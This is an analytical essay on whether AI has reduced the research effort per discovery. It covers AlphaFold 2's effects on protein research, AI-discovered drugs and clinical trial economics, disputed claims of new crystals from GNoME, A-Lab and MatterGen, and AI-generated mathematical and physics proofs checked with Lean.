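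AI also changed whom laboratories hired. Cavalli's *Responding to Advances in AI* studied how the academic laboratories that competed against the first AlphaFold in CASP changed after it appeared in 2018. Cavalli expected laboratory heads with broad expertise to shrink their groups and specialists to expand theirs. According to Hill and Stein, he found that laboratories run by life science specialists responded by hiring more computer scientists.

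Established scientists seem to have gained most from AlphaFold 2. *The Impacts of AI at Scale* (Yu, 2026) found that highly cited scientists were twice as likely as less-cited ones to incorporate it successfully into their research. Papers on protein structures also came to have more experienced lead authors on average. AI could ease the burden of knowledge by sparing newcomers years of learning, as AlphaFold 2 does, so one might have hoped that lead authors would become less experienced.

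### More basic research, but little sign of new drugs

Predicted structures can also help the many biologists who never determine structures themselves. Researchers studying zebrafish fertilisation, for example, knew that a protein on the egg was essential but not how it recognised sperm. A prediction for Tmem81, a little-known sperm protein, led them to suspect that it forms a complex with two others, and they confirmed this by experiment. Kellogg Insight's *What happens when AI transforms a specialized field overnight* notes that biologists may have neglected some such proteins because the experiments were impractical, not necessarily because they lacked interest.

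Hill and Stein measured this effect by comparing proteins without a known structure to proteins that already had one, for which AlphaFold 2 added little. They took 546,646 proteins from a database in which trained biologists link each protein to the important papers about it, and excluded papers that determine structures. About 8% of the proteins had an experimental structure before July 2021. After AlphaFold 2's release, research on the other 92% rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on that 8%, and by 35 to 40% by 2024. In the later version of the paper, the overall rise is 23 to 32%.

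These are relative changes, and the absolute numbers fell. In the regression that counts all papers, the number per solved protein was about 39% lower after 2021 than before, and the number per unsolved protein was about 29% lower. Much of the drop may come from delays in adding papers to the database, which would affect both groups. The study is therefore good evidence that attention shifted towards unsolved proteins, but weak evidence that biologists produced more research overall. Counting each paper once, somewhat under half of the papers before AlphaFold 2 were on unsolved proteins. A 22% rise in papers on them would have increased the total by only about 10%, even if the extra work displaced no other research.

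Hill and Stein also checked whether AlphaFold 2 caused the shift. By 2024, papers about unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold 2 papers about 50% more often than papers about solved proteins did. This is consistent with AlphaFold 2 causing the shift, but only about 2% of all the papers cited them, too few to explain the whole shift unless many users don't cite the tool. They also compared very short proteins just above and below the minimum length for which DeepMind made predictions. Research increased far more on the proteins with predictions, but there were so few proteins that the estimated increase for 2024 ranges from twofold to two-hundredfold.

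Drug research showed no such shift. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein, and estimated that these tests rose 2% for unsolved proteins, with a margin of error from a 22% fall to a 34% rise. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise as large as the one in basic research. Drug companies also keep many of their tests secret, so the data would not show a change mainly inside firms.

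Patents show a similar pattern. According to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, the later version of the paper found no statistically significant rise up to 2025 in medical patents that refer to previously unsolved proteins, and a rise of only 5 to 10% since then. By contrast, when researchers link a gene to a disease, related patent applications more than double within four to five years. Drug developers apparently respond much more to learning what a protein does in a disease than to learning its shape.

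Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found more favourable results in *Impacts of AI in Science*, a commissioned analysis of 5 million papers, patents and structures. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, and work building on it was 22.6 to 34.2% more likely to be cited by a patent. But other frontier methods in the field had about the same effect on patents. Scientists may also choose the newest tools for their most promising projects, which would have attracted more patents anyway.

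Companies will not test molecules against a protein until someone has shown that it matters in a disease, which takes long experiments in cells and animals. This is a more likely reason for the lack of new drug research than biologists having already solved the structures of all the useful proteins. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that up to 4,500 human proteins could be drug targets, of which approved drugs use only about 15%. Papers on how the newly predicted proteins relate to disease had increased strongly by 2024, so drug research may follow.

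### Searching for molecules and enzymes

Other AI systems search for the drug candidates themselves. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, announced a model that precisely predicts how proteins interact with potential drugs. Scientific American reports that the results impressed scientists in the field, but that the company is keeping the model proprietary and its 27-page technical report gives little information about how to reproduce it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much effort the model saves.

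General-purpose language models have begun to do similar work. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In laboratory tests, about 11% of the designs bound to their targets, with evidence of binding for all five targets. Specialised models helped supply the amino acid sequences and choose which candidates to test.

At that rate, a laboratory needs about nine tests per protein that binds. If the designs succeed or fail independently, 20 tests give a 90% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.89^20). But a useful drug must also bind strongly, reach the right tissue, avoid affecting other proteins and be safe, and most of the cost of testing for these properties comes later.

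A cheap AI search can still leave most of the work of a discovery to be done. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists use to edit genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours, or roughly $600,000 at the $30 an hour that Anthropic's researchers assume for an agent. In early October nobody knew what the system does. Finding out takes experiments, and the agent-hours don't include that work.

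How much human work went into the search is also disputed. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them. If the Copenhagen team made the discovery first, the case shows how fast the agents can search, but not that they reduced the effort needed to discover something new.

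### Fewer drugs per billion dollars

Drug development has one of the best-known declines in research productivity. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. Research productivity in computer chips fell slightly more slowly, halving about every ten years. They called the decline in drug development Eroom's Law, after Moore's Law with "Moore" spelled backwards. The decline stopped around 2010, according to *Breaking Eroom's Law* (Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, 2020), and the number of drugs per dollar has recovered a little since, though this recovery began long before AlphaFold 2.

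Estimates of the cost of developing one approved drug vary a lot. In *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016) used confidential data from ten companies to estimate the cost at $2.6 billion in 2013 dollars. Just under $1.4 billion of this is money that companies spend, including on drugs that fail. The rest is the return that investors could have earned elsewhere during development.

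Clinical trials take up most of the development time. They have three phases. The first mainly tests safety in a small group, the second tests for signs that the drug works, and the third compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many patients. The table's averages for all drugs cover 2011 to 2020 and come from a 2021 report by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry association. The last column comes from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024).

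| Stage | Average length | Success rate, all drugs | Success rate, AI-discovered drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | 80–90% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | about 40% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | too few drugs |
| Regulators' review | 1.3 years | 91% | too few drugs |

Multiplying the success rates at each stage for all drugs gives a 7.9% chance that a molecule entering trials becomes an approved drug. If AI-discovered molecules pass phase 1 in 85% of cases and phase 2 in 40%, and then do as well as other drugs, their chance is 18%, more than double. But the phase 2 figure is based on about ten molecules, so the true phase 2 rate could plausibly be anywhere between 17% and 69%. The high phase 1 rate is better supported. It suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that the body tolerates, though companies may also have started with well-understood targets, for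 which any new drug is less likely to cause unexpected problems.

At the end of 2025, the most advanced drug that was arguably designed by AI was zasocitinib, a treatment for psoriasis. Its owner, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in phase 3 trials. Its designers relied heavily on physical simulation as well as machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends partly on the definition.

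Rentosertib, a treatment for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a clearer case because the company Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule. Insilico took only about 18 months to get from the target to the molecule, which it chose in early 2021, but results from an early phase 2 trial weren't published until more than four years later, in 2025. Among the trial's 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20. The groups were small and the trial mainly tested safety.

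### Faster discovery or more successful trials?

Suppose a drug takes 15 years to develop: three to find the molecule, one and a half for animal studies, and ten and a half for trials and review. If AI makes the first step three times as fast, the total falls to 13 years, a speed-up of 1.15 times. Even if AI found the molecule instantly, the drug would still take 12 years, a maximum speed-up of 1.25 times.

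Costs need a different calculation, because companies pay for the failures too:

cost per approved drug = (D + T) / p

D is the cost of finding a candidate and testing it in animals, T is the average amount the company then spends on trials per candidate, and p is the chance of approval. In the data of DiMasi and colleagues, D is about $51 million, T is $114 million and p is 11.8%, which is somewhat higher than in the table above. The next table shows how changing one thing at a time affects the cost. When more candidates pass an early phase, T rises because more of them go on to expensive later trials.

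| Change | Cost per approved drug | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.40 billion | |
| Discovery and animal studies cost half as much | $1.18 billion | 15% |
| Discovery and animal studies are free | $0.97 billion | 31% |
| Phase 1 success rises from 60% to 85% | $1.20 billion | 14% |
| Phase 2 success rises from 36% to 50% | $1.12 billion | 20% |
| Phase 2 success rises from 36% to 71% | $0.93 billion | 34% |

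Doubling the success rate in phase 2 would thus save slightly more than making all the work before trials free. Either change would make up for about five years of decline at the old rate of Eroom's Law. A higher success rate would also yield more drugs from the same number of candidates, while cheaper discovery would only lower the cost of each candidate.

These figures understate the value of early savings because money spent on discovery is tied up the longest. Work before trials accounts for 31% of actual spending, but 43% of the $2.6 billion total that includes the cost of waiting. But companies may use cheaper discovery to send more candidates of the same quality into trials. The cost of trials per approved drug would then not change, and the queue for patients and trial sites would grow. Scientists already report a similar growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

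Phase 2 is hard to improve because many drugs fail there when blocking the target protein does not help patients, a problem that better molecules do little to solve. Choosing better targets helps more. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) found that a drug is 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to approval if human genetics links its target to the disease. AI could therefore save more research effort by helping biologists understand diseases than by supplying chemists with more molecules. The new research on proteins that AlphaFold 2 made visible may help, but a target that biologists identify in 2026 would normally not lead to an approved drug until the late 2030s.

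## New materials: many predictions, few confirmed discoveries, and a withdrawn study

Like drug developers, materials scientists can propose candidates much faster than they can test them. Batteries, solar cells and computer chips depend on inorganic crystals, and AI models have predicted hundreds of thousands of new ones. Chemists have made only a tiny fraction of these, and several of the best-known successes appear to be compounds that were already known.

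### How a model finds a stable crystal

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in every direction. To propose a new one, a program usually takes a known crystal and swaps some of its elements for similar ones, or takes a chemical formula and tries random arrangements of the atoms. It then estimates whether the result would be stable. The standard method is density functional theory (DFT), which uses quantum mechanics to approximate a crystal's energy.

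A low energy is not enough, because a compound can still break down into other compounds whose combined energy is even lower. Researchers therefore calculate

decomposition energy = energy of the crystal − lowest energy of any mix of competing substances made of the same atoms

If the result is zero or negative, no known alternative is more stable. Such crystals form the "convex hull", the boundary of the lowest energies at each composition. A crystal slightly above the hull may still be worth making, since some unstable materials, such as diamond, last almost indefinitely. A crystal on the hull can end up above it when somebody finds a more stable competitor.

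In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) used GNoME, a specialised model from Google DeepMind, to reduce the number of density functional theory (DFT) calculations needed to find stable crystals. They generated over a billion candidates, discarded most of them using GNoME, checked the rest with DFT and trained the next version of the model on the results. Over six rounds, the share of selected structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%, so the number of DFT calculations per stable crystal fell from at least 17 to about 1.2.

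GNoME's search found 2.2 million structures more stable than the known alternatives. Of these, 381,000 remain stable when they are also compared with one another. About 48,000 stable crystals were known before. Of the new ones, 736 matched crystals that laboratories had made independently. These matches are good evidence that GNoME can predict real crystals, but they don't show that it saved any laboratory work, because chemists had made those crystals without its help.

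### A-Lab's 17 days

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that a team in Berkeley built to make predicted crystals faster. The team chose targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, and checked their stability against Google DeepMind's data. Of 432 candidates that passed the first filters, 146 looked stable in air, and the team picked 57 whose ingredients were easy to get.

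For each target, models trained on published recipes propose up to five ways to make it. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in a furnace, grind the product and measure how it scatters X-rays. Other models identify what the sample contains by comparing its X-ray pattern with those of known and predicted crystals. If the target makes up less than half of the sample, an algorithm uses the reactions observed so far to suggest another recipe.

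The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The corrected version reports 36 from 57, a success rate of 63%. A-Lab tested 353 recipes, about ten for each compound it made, and only 30% worked. Slow reactions caused 11 of the 17 clear failures. The researchers obtained two more targets by regrinding some of the failed samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures.

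### Were the compounds new?

Chemists soon objected to the word "new". Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through all the compounds that A-Lab had reported and concluded that none was new. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 compounds that the original paper counted as full successes. (The corrected total is also 36, but it covers a slightly different set.)

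| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the X-ray data very poorly | 18 |
| The structure fitted to the data is not the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms are ordered as predicted, although a disordered version is known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the main database of known crystals | 3 |

The most common problem concerns disorder. In many real crystals, two similar elements randomly occupy the same kind of position. DFT can't represent a position that is half one element and half another, so databases of calculated crystals give each element its own positions. A model can then predict an ordered version of a compound that chemists have known for decades in its disordered form. For example, five of A-Lab's compounds were probably lead antimony oxides from a family that chemists described in the 1980s.

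DFT also describes crystals at absolute zero, but chemists make them in furnaces, where disorder can make them more stable. If two elements randomly share a set of positions in equal amounts, the disorder lowers the crystal's free energy by kT ln 2 per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV), or 15 meV per atom if one atom in five is in such a position. Ignoring disorder can therefore matter more than GNoME's typical error of 11 meV per atom or the 10 meV above the hull that A-Lab allowed for its targets.

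Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, replied in December 2023 with additional data. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. The formal reply came later in Nature, in *Author Correction*, where Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

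The correction addresses only part of the criticism. It counts a disordered version of a target as a success, so A-Lab may well have made most of what it set out to make without discovering anything. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published plots and do not claim that their fits are definitive. But *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance*, a 2025 study of ways to compare crystals, also found close matches in the database of known crystals for all 43 compounds that A-Lab had reported, including partial successes. The search took a few seconds. A close match does not prove that two crystals are the same, but chemists can use it to decide which claims to check first.

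### Were GNoME's crystals new and useful?

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" that any of the crystals on GNoME's list were all three of credible, novel and useful. They picked ten entries at random and traced every one to a known crystal structure. Many entries depend on an unlikely ordering of nearly identical elements, such as neighbouring rare earths.

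Some entries are impractical because they contain radioactive or very scarce elements. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, which are radioactive and available only in minute quantities, and another 23,529 of other highly radioactive elements. Together these make up 11% of the 384,870 entries in the published database. Cheetham and Seshadri also object to calling the entries "materials", a word chemists usually reserve for compounds with some demonstrated use. But they think the predicted compositions are mostly believable and the method is sound.

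Google DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in the paper and that scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. This response addresses the doubt about credibility better than the doubts about novelty and usefulness.

Later work has not settled how common the disorder problem is. The 2026 paper *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* compared a sample of GNoME's crystals with known disordered ones and found a possible disordered parent for only 0.73% of the sample. But the paper treats this figure as a lower bound, because the databases lack many disordered crystals, and it cites predictions that a majority of GNoME's structures are prone to disorder.

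The disorder problem has also affected a newer kind of model. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, generates crystals with requested properties, such as a given hardness. Its developers knew about the problem and tried to screen for it. To validate the model, they made one of the crystals it proposed, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, and measured a resistance to compression of 169 gigapascals.

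Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded that the sample belonged to a series of compounds known since 1971. A close relative, with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, was in MatterGen's training data and has a higher measured resistance to compression, at 181 gigapascals. The laboratory had therefore made and tested an AI-proposed material that was neither new in any important sense nor better than the known one. This single example doesn't show how often MatterGen repeats known compounds. The review *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) describes newer generative models that learn directly from disordered crystals, which may reduce the problem.

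### The study that MIT disowned

Counts of predicted crystals don't measure how much research effort AI saves. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint that seemed to measure this. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* described a large company that introduced an AI tool for materials discovery to its scientists in random order. According to The Decoder, the company supposedly had over 1,000 researchers, and those with the tool found 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations.

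If these figures were accurate, the effort per material would have fallen by 31% (1 − 1/1.44), but the effort per product innovation by only 15%. This pattern would fit AI speeding up the search for materials while later steps remain slow. The preprint also reported that the best scientists almost doubled their output because they could tell which of the tool's suggestions were worth testing, while the bottom third gained little.

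The paper quickly gained wide attention. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress all cited it. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel Prize, called it "fantastic", according to Futurism.

Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor later took their doubts about the paper to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. MIT announced on May 16, in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn and contacted the journal to which Toner-Rodgers had submitted it. He had left MIT by then. Acemoglu and Autor said that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion.

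MIT did not explain what was wrong with the data, citing student privacy laws and its own policy. Its statement leaves the size of AI's effect on materials research unknown, but doesn't show that there is no effect. The loss is serious because the study reported both randomized access to the tool and results from first discovery to finished product, which other evidence on AI and research output mostly lacks. Surveys of time saved and counts of papers cannot replace it. Forecasts that used the 44% figure, and arguments based on this paper that AI mainly helps the best scientists, need another basis.

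### What automated laboratories produce

Automated laboratories have become faster and more varied since A-Lab's first run. According to *Infrastructure First* (2026), a person doing conventional laboratory work usually completes only a few experiments a day. A-Lab tested about 21 recipes a day. Laboratories with a narrower task can be much faster. One can make up to 6,048 thin films a day (*Infrastructure First*), and another tested 30 catalysts for converting carbon dioxide in two hours (*The convergent laboratory*, 2026).

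These figures measure experiments per laboratory, not discoveries per researcher. A-Lab's staff still load the powders, clean the sample holders and deal with faults, which occurred at an average rate of 3.9% across its stations. The title of a June 2026 *Scientific American* article describes the arrangement: *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). Equipment also counts as research effort, and Carnegie Mellon University's shared automated laboratory has over 80 major instruments in 60,000 square feet.

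A-Lab's successor works inside a sealed glovebox, so it can handle materials that react with air, including many promising battery materials. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) reports a campaign to make lithium compounds for solid-state batteries, covering 19 metals. The lab synthesizes the compounds autonomously, but measuring their structure and electrical behaviour is only partly automated.

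AI can also reduce the number of experiments needed. Sun (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, reports on a laboratory at Duke University that grows semiconductors a few atoms thick. Its students expected to spend months finding the right conditions. A model chose settings based on the literature and the laboratory's equipment, and the crystal grew on the first attempt. The students' estimate is not a measured comparison, and one success may be luck. But if models often found a working recipe the first time, a laboratory like A-Lab could make the same number of compounds with about a tenth of the experiments.

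### Which step now limits the field

Synthesis is still far too slow to test all the predictions. At A-Lab's rate of 57 targets in 17 days, one such lab would need about 310 years to attempt all 381,000 of GNoME's crystals. Nobody would want to make all of them, so a good ranking would help, but predicted stability may not provide one. Among A-Lab's targets, which were all close to the hull or below it, Szymanski and colleagues found no clear link between decomposition energy and whether synthesis succeeded.

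Language models have not yet removed this limit. *Material Discovery Bench*, a test by the company Discovered Materials, asked seven of them to find heat-conducting insulators for computer chips. All seven found new candidates by computation, but only one of the candidates had a plausible synthesis route.

Once a laboratory has automated synthesis, characterisation becomes the main limit on confirmed discoveries. A-Lab could routinely make a sample and take its X-ray pattern, but it could not reliably tell a new compound from a disordered old one. Leeman and colleagues consider automated analysis of such patterns unreliable, and X-rays alone sometimes cannot identify a compound, because elements with similar numbers of electrons look almost the same. Suppose a chemist needs two days per compound to refit the data, rule out known alternatives and measure the composition by another method.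 Checking A-Lab's 40 reported successes would then take 80 working days, almost five times as long as the experiments. Better automatic checks against known crystals, including disordered ones, would reduce this backlog, which a faster robot would only increase.

Scaling up comes later and matters most for whether a material gets used. A factory must be able to make the material cheaply and consistently, and Sun notes that making something once is often easier than making it reliably a hundred times. The published results from GNoME, A-Lab and MatterGen stop at calculations, small samples and laboratory tests, so they can't show whether AI has reduced the effort needed to develop a material that people use.

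## Mathematics and theoretical physics: when finding an answer becomes cheap

If a model can find a proof and a computer can check it, a mathematical result requires none of the physical steps that slow down materials science and drug development. In the second half of 2026, AI systems solved open problems faster than experts could read the solutions. In early November, one of them proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which dates from 2009 and concerns the limits of quantum computers. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that AI was solving long-standing problems too quickly for him to write about each one.

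### A network algorithm and a physics calculation

Suppose a company wants to connect several towns by cable and knows what each possible link would cost. The cheapest set of links that joins all the towns is called a minimum spanning tree. For decades computer scientists looked for an algorithm that finds it without making random choices and in linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the network. Their best algorithm was slower than linear by a factor called α, which grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network a computer could store.

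In November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song solved the problem in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they credit OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra with generating the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own work was to verify the proof carefully, then simplify and clarify it. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had once spent about two years on the same problem. Before the end of the month, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding the shortest routes through a network, cited the new algorithm. Astra also helped with that paper.

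The physics calculation began with a public challenge from Matt von Hippel, a science writer and former theoretical physicist, who wrote in August 2026 that he would take notice if AI solved one of the long-standing problems in his old field. He explains in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) that he wanted a problem that was hard because of the amount of computation it required, since nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until somebody has found it.

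Physicists use scattering amplitudes to predict how particles behave when they collide. They calculate an amplitude by adding corrections called loops, and the work grows exponentially with the number of loops, so most calculations stop at two or three. Lance Dixon's group went from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023 for six-particle collisions in a simplified theory that physicists use to test new methods.

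A team at Anthropic gave the nine-loop problem to Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, in a one-sentence prompt, and after that only asked it to report its progress every few hours. Claude ran for several days, according to *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. Claude used the method that Dixon and others had developed, which starts with all the functions that could be the answer and uses physical laws to narrow them down. It did the calculation in two independent ways and got the same values for more than 100,000 coefficients. Dixon then verified the result independently.

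Each of the two calculations cost $1,000 to $2,000. At the $95 an hour that Anthropic's researchers assume for a scientist, both together cost as much as 21 to 42 hours of a physicist's time. But the problem was easier than it sounds. von Hippel (2026), in *It Got to My Field*, notes that the method was a known recipe and that another group got most of the result at about the same time with much less help from AI. (Anthropic paid von Hippel for the first article; by his account, it could propose only light edits.)

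He also reports that running the language model made up at least 90% of the computing cost, so the computing would have cost about a tenth as much if a physicist had written the code. Claude therefore saved research effort if a physicist would have needed more than about 10 to 20 hours to write the code for one of the calculations, which seems very likely at the frontier of the field.

More famous problems can cost far more to solve. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Von Hippel puts the cost at $15 million, equivalent to a year of research effort by 100 people at $150,000 each. That may still be a bargain for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. However,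 effort per discovery also has to include the computing used on problems that models fail to solve, and companies mostly announce their successes.

### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians traditionally check a proof by reading it. *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, points out that few people are qualified and willing to check long, specialised proofs. Mistakes can also be hard to spot. In 2019 Aaronson blogged about an attempted proof of his own conjecture, but the proof turned out to be wrong.

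A proof assistant removes most of this work. The best known is Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof. A small program then checks that each step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if there is a gap. This check requires no knowledge of the subject. Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow work for specialists, but AI companies now routinely release a Lean version along with the paper. Aaronson considers this a much higher standard of correctness than journals normally require.

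Suppose a referee needs an hour for each page of a 100-page proof. If a computer has checked a formal version, the referee only has to read the definitions and the theorem. If those fill five pages, the referee needs five hours instead of 100, and a longer proof would not increase that time.

People still have to make sure that the formal theorem is the one they wanted. For example, an author who means to state the famous conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes might write "two odd numbers" instead, and a computer will accept a proof of that easy statement. Gasarch (2026) writes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that the issue is mistakes in translating a theorem into Lean, not bugs in Lean itself.

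The experts who reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists spent much of their time on this question. Yang–Mills theory, which dates from 1954, is one of the foundations of particle physics. Physicists had calculated with its quantum version for decades, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions until an internal OpenAI model did so in October 2026. The proof answers half of a prize problem that Jaffe and Witten set out in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*.

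OpenAI recruited outside experts for each of the three sets of results it announced that month, according to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026). Their job was to verify and explain the proofs, check which earlier work they relied on and decide how to release them. The Nobel laureate David Gross chaired the five-member Yang–Mills committee, which included Jaffe. In early November, Douglas and colleagues were comparing the Lean version's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

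*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), a statement dated November 25, explains that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The five experts checking the proof formulated stronger tests, and it passed. Their work took about a month, so even if they did nothing else, they spent at most about five months of expert time on a problem that had been open for decades. Such checks may get easier as people translate more of physics into Lean. In March, *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) did this for the simplest quantum field theory in four dimensions, in which particles do not interact.

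### Problems that suit the model

Gains of this size depend on choosing the right problem. In *Vibe physics*, the Harvard physicist Schwartz (2026) describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation without touching a file himself. The resulting paper took two weeks instead of the usual year, but it went through more than 110 drafts, and Schwartz found he needed his own expertise to judge whether they were correct.

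By October, Schwartz (2026, *Claude-shaped science*) had stopped treating Claude like a graduate student and instead let it look for "Claude-shaped" problems, the ones best suited to what current models can do. Models cover every field to some extent, so they can connect a problem in one field to a method from another that solves it. For example, particle physicists have sophisticated methods for simplifying the integrals that describe collisions. The same methods work on integrals that biologists need for comparing possible evolutionary trees, but few people know both subjects.

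To make such transfers easier, Schwartz (2026, *BootLoops*) built a toolkit of programs for exact calculation. A person sets the target and the standard of accuracy. Claude plans the calculation, runs the programs and writes new ones where none exist, including about 100 for particle physics integrals alone. The programs compute every number, so nobody has to trust the model's memory or judgement. For many of the integrals, a separate numerical calculation can confirm the answer to hundreds of digits, so checking takes little effort, as it does with Lean.

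Schwartz stresses that none of the toolkit's ingredients is new. The toolkit is valuable because it spares people the years it takes to learn a second field, which would ease the burden of knowledge. But the connections Claude found to ecology, population genetics and other fields were often correct but scientifically unremarkable, and Schwartz had to work with experts in those fields to find questions they cared about. A model can thus spare people from learning a field's methods, but they still have to learn which of its questions matter. Evidence for benefits outside physics is also still limited, because the BootLoops paper gives results only for particle physics integrals and one classic integral from mathematics, and just describes the other uses.

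A single success can mislead people about how much AI speeds up a whole field. Suppose a model suits a fifth of a field's work and does that part 26 times as fast, the speedup Schwartz got by finishing in two weeks instead of a year. If the field still needs all of its work done, it will finish only 1.24 times as fast. Researchers can gain more by switching to problems that suit the model, but those may not be the most important ones.

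### Understanding, credit and false leads

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which Moshkovitz had tried for many years to prove. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding a solution even slightly better than existing methods guarantee is as hard as the hardest problems of their type. A computer had checked the proof, but Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Much of it was unclear, and the citations were often irrelevant.

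About four weeks later, Moshkovitz was lecturing on the proof. According to Aaronson in *Podcast about the Topic*, she had studied it closely with GPT-6 Astra and colleagues including Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and Subhash Khot, who had posed the conjecture. If four experts spent four weeks on each of the 372 results, the work would take about 6,000 person-weeks, or some 120 person-years. Most of the results will not get that much attention, and models can do part of the explaining. Gasarch mentions that Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one, but he expects that people will still need time to produce accounts that are enlightening as well as readable.

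Crediting earlier research also takes effort. Gross's committee found that OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof did not properly credit the work it rests on. The committee had held back the proof during its review, which caused much controversy. On November 25 it released all of OpenAI's remaining material, marked as unassessed, and said it would release further material without delay until physicists agreed on a policy. It still thinks a short, fixed delay would be better, because a proof could then appear with an account of what it establishes.

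Companies can also duplicate each other's research. On November 23, Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP are different, a central conjecture about how hard certain formulas are to compute, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. Aaronson thought the techniques looked similar. Two laboratories did the research, but the field gained little more than one answer. In the idea production function, λ represents this crowding.

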